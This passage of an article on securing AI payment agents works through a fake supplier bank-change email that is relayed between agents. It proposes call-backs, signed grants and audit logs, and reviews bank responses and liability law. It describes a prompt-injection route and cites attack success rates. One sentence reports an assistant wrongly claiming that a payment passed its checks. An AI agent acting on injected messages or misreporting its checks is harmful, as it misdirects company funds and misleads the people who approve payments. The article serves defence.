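Good records help a company understand a bad payment and stop the next one, though they can't prevent the first. Sotiropoulos recommends logging everything with its provenance. For the invoice chain, that would include the original email, each message as the next agent received it, the grants and any phone call. The log would also contain bank details, so the company would need to protect it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends letting users withdraw an agent's authority easily, with effect before its next transaction.

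### The invoice under these rules

Suppose the pump company adopts all eight rules and receives the same two emails: a fake notice about a new bank account and, a week later, the supplier's genuine invoice for $18,400.

The email agent accepts the notice as real and requests a change to the supplier's record. The agent has no permission to edit the record, so its request stays pending with the field "confirmed by telephone" set to "no". An employee calls the supplier's old number, learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks, and rejects the request a week before the invoice arrives.

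The other rules matter when something goes wrong with that call, or when the attacker tries another route:

| What goes wrong | Who gets the money | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes the call | The supplier | The file still has the old account number |
| The email agent reports the new number as a fact | The supplier | The payment software ignores account numbers in messages |
| An outsider poses as the procurement agent and requests a payment | Nobody | The request has no valid signature or grant |
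| An employee marks the change as confirmed without calling | The fraudster | The file now has the fraudster's number, and every later check passes |

In the last case, the signatures are genuine, the grant covers $18,400, and different agents handle the file and the payment. The company would lose the money, but its records would show who confirmed the change. It could make this mistake less likely by requiring evidence of the call from the telephone system instead of accepting a ticked box.

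The supplier file and the call-back provide nearly all the protection against the fake bank notice, because authentication and signed grants don't catch it. A small company should start with the file and the call-back, since both are cheap and neither requires a new standard.

### Objections

The rules would delay some payments. Suppose the company has 500 suppliers and 5% of them change banks each year. That means 25 calls, which at 15 minutes each would take a little over six hours a year, and only payments to those suppliers would have to wait. Narrow grants could cause more delay, since a manager has to approve each unexpected expense.

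Approval fatigue is a more serious problem. A manager who has to approve 400 payments a month will soon stop reading them. Goodwin recommends pausing only riskier transactions, such as those with unusual merchants, atypical amounts or new payment systems. The pump invoice has a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount, so the company would have to add changed bank accounts to that list. The finance employee in Sotiropoulos's example could have stopped the payment, but relied on the assistant's claim that it had passed the checks. It would be better for the approval screen to show the old account number, the new one and the record of the phone call, without an agent's summary.

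A company also can't impose its rules on another company's agents. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that the biggest barrier to preparing for purchases by agents was uncertainty about which technical standards or protocols to adopt, cited by 39% of respondents. This is a good objection to relying on signatures, grants and status fields between companies, because both companies' software has to understand them. It hardly applies to the supplier file and the call-back, which the manufacturer can adopt alone. Until the manufacturer and its supplier agree on a format, the manufacturer can treat every claim from the supplier's agent as unverified.

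Finally, Louck and colleagues conclude that a defence can't depend on better models. Their attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across eight model versions, so a company could try to choose a resistant one, which might make the rules unnecessary. But the attack also succeeded in 50.7% of decisions by thirteen other agents.

Call-backs would still be needed with better models, though such models could well make some safeguards against prompt injection unnecessary. Even an excellent model couldn't determine from the fake notice alone whether the supplier had really changed banks. The most sensible response would be to have somebody call the supplier, which the rules require anyway and which companies also require when intelligent employees handle such notices.

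### Who would enforce the rules?

OWASP can't make anyone follow its guidance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "adoption challenge" that offers recognition and certification, which may persuade some companies.

Card networks have more power. Goodwin explains that Visa requires companies that provide payments by agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits, and keep records. Breaking a network's rules can lead to fines. These rules wouldn't protect the pump company, though, if it paid its $18,400 invoice by bank transfer.

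Banks can block AI agents from customers' accounts, but this can shut out well-designed agents along with dangerous ones. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that major US banks were restricting such access. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* warns that banks without a reliable way to identify agents may have to decline legitimate transactions.

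Some banks are asking for common rules. On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and privacy breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Their report describes customers who like the idea of shopping agents but worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to fraud. These customers also don't know who would help them if that happened. The banks highlight agents that enter people's card details directly into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection.

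The six banks plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including mandatory disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for and authorized, and of what happened before and after the payment. The pump company would need a similar record to trace its $18,400.

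The banks' warning is about consumer shopping, so it doesn't directly address supplier invoices. It may also have come late, because financial technology and payment companies are already going ahead, according to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026). *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in November that an industry group in Asia had begun a 12-month programme on agents that make payments for consumers and businesses in six markets, including India, Japan and Singapore. The programme will produce policy recommendations, so any binding rules that follow are probably more than a year away.

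### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

In the United States, the pump company would probably bear the loss. Business payments and wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted with little variation. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. The payment agent would log in with the company's valid credentials, so the bank would have a good defence.

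Consumers who give an agent access to their bank accounts are in a similar position. US law presumes that they authorised the agent's transfers, even ones that went beyond what they intended. Credit cards protect them better, because they can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss.

The company might try to recover its money from the business that supplied the agent, but the law on this is much less settled. Payments Dive quotes Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, on agents that buy something nobody asked for: "The rules here are not fully formed yet." Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* predicts a larger version of the long disputes over who was responsible for scams on Zelle, a US instant-payment service.

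Goodwin expects these cases to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reports that courts had yet to apply the law of agency, which determines when one party can bind another, to autonomous AI. An early question under that law is whether the agent acted within its authority, which may be express or implied. A manager who tells the payment agent to pay matched invoices has expressly authorised it to pay the supplier $18,400. The company and the vendor could still argue over whether that instruction implied permission to use a new account number. The company would have a much stronger case if the agent had taken the number from a message when a signed grant allowed payments only to the account in the supplier file.

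The pump company would probably bear the loss, so it has the strongest reason to enforce the rules. Its bank may be able to help. The two could agree on a security procedure under which the bank holds any payment to a new account until a named employee confirms it. If the bank then sent $18,400 to a new account without that confirmation, the company would have a better chance of getting the money back.
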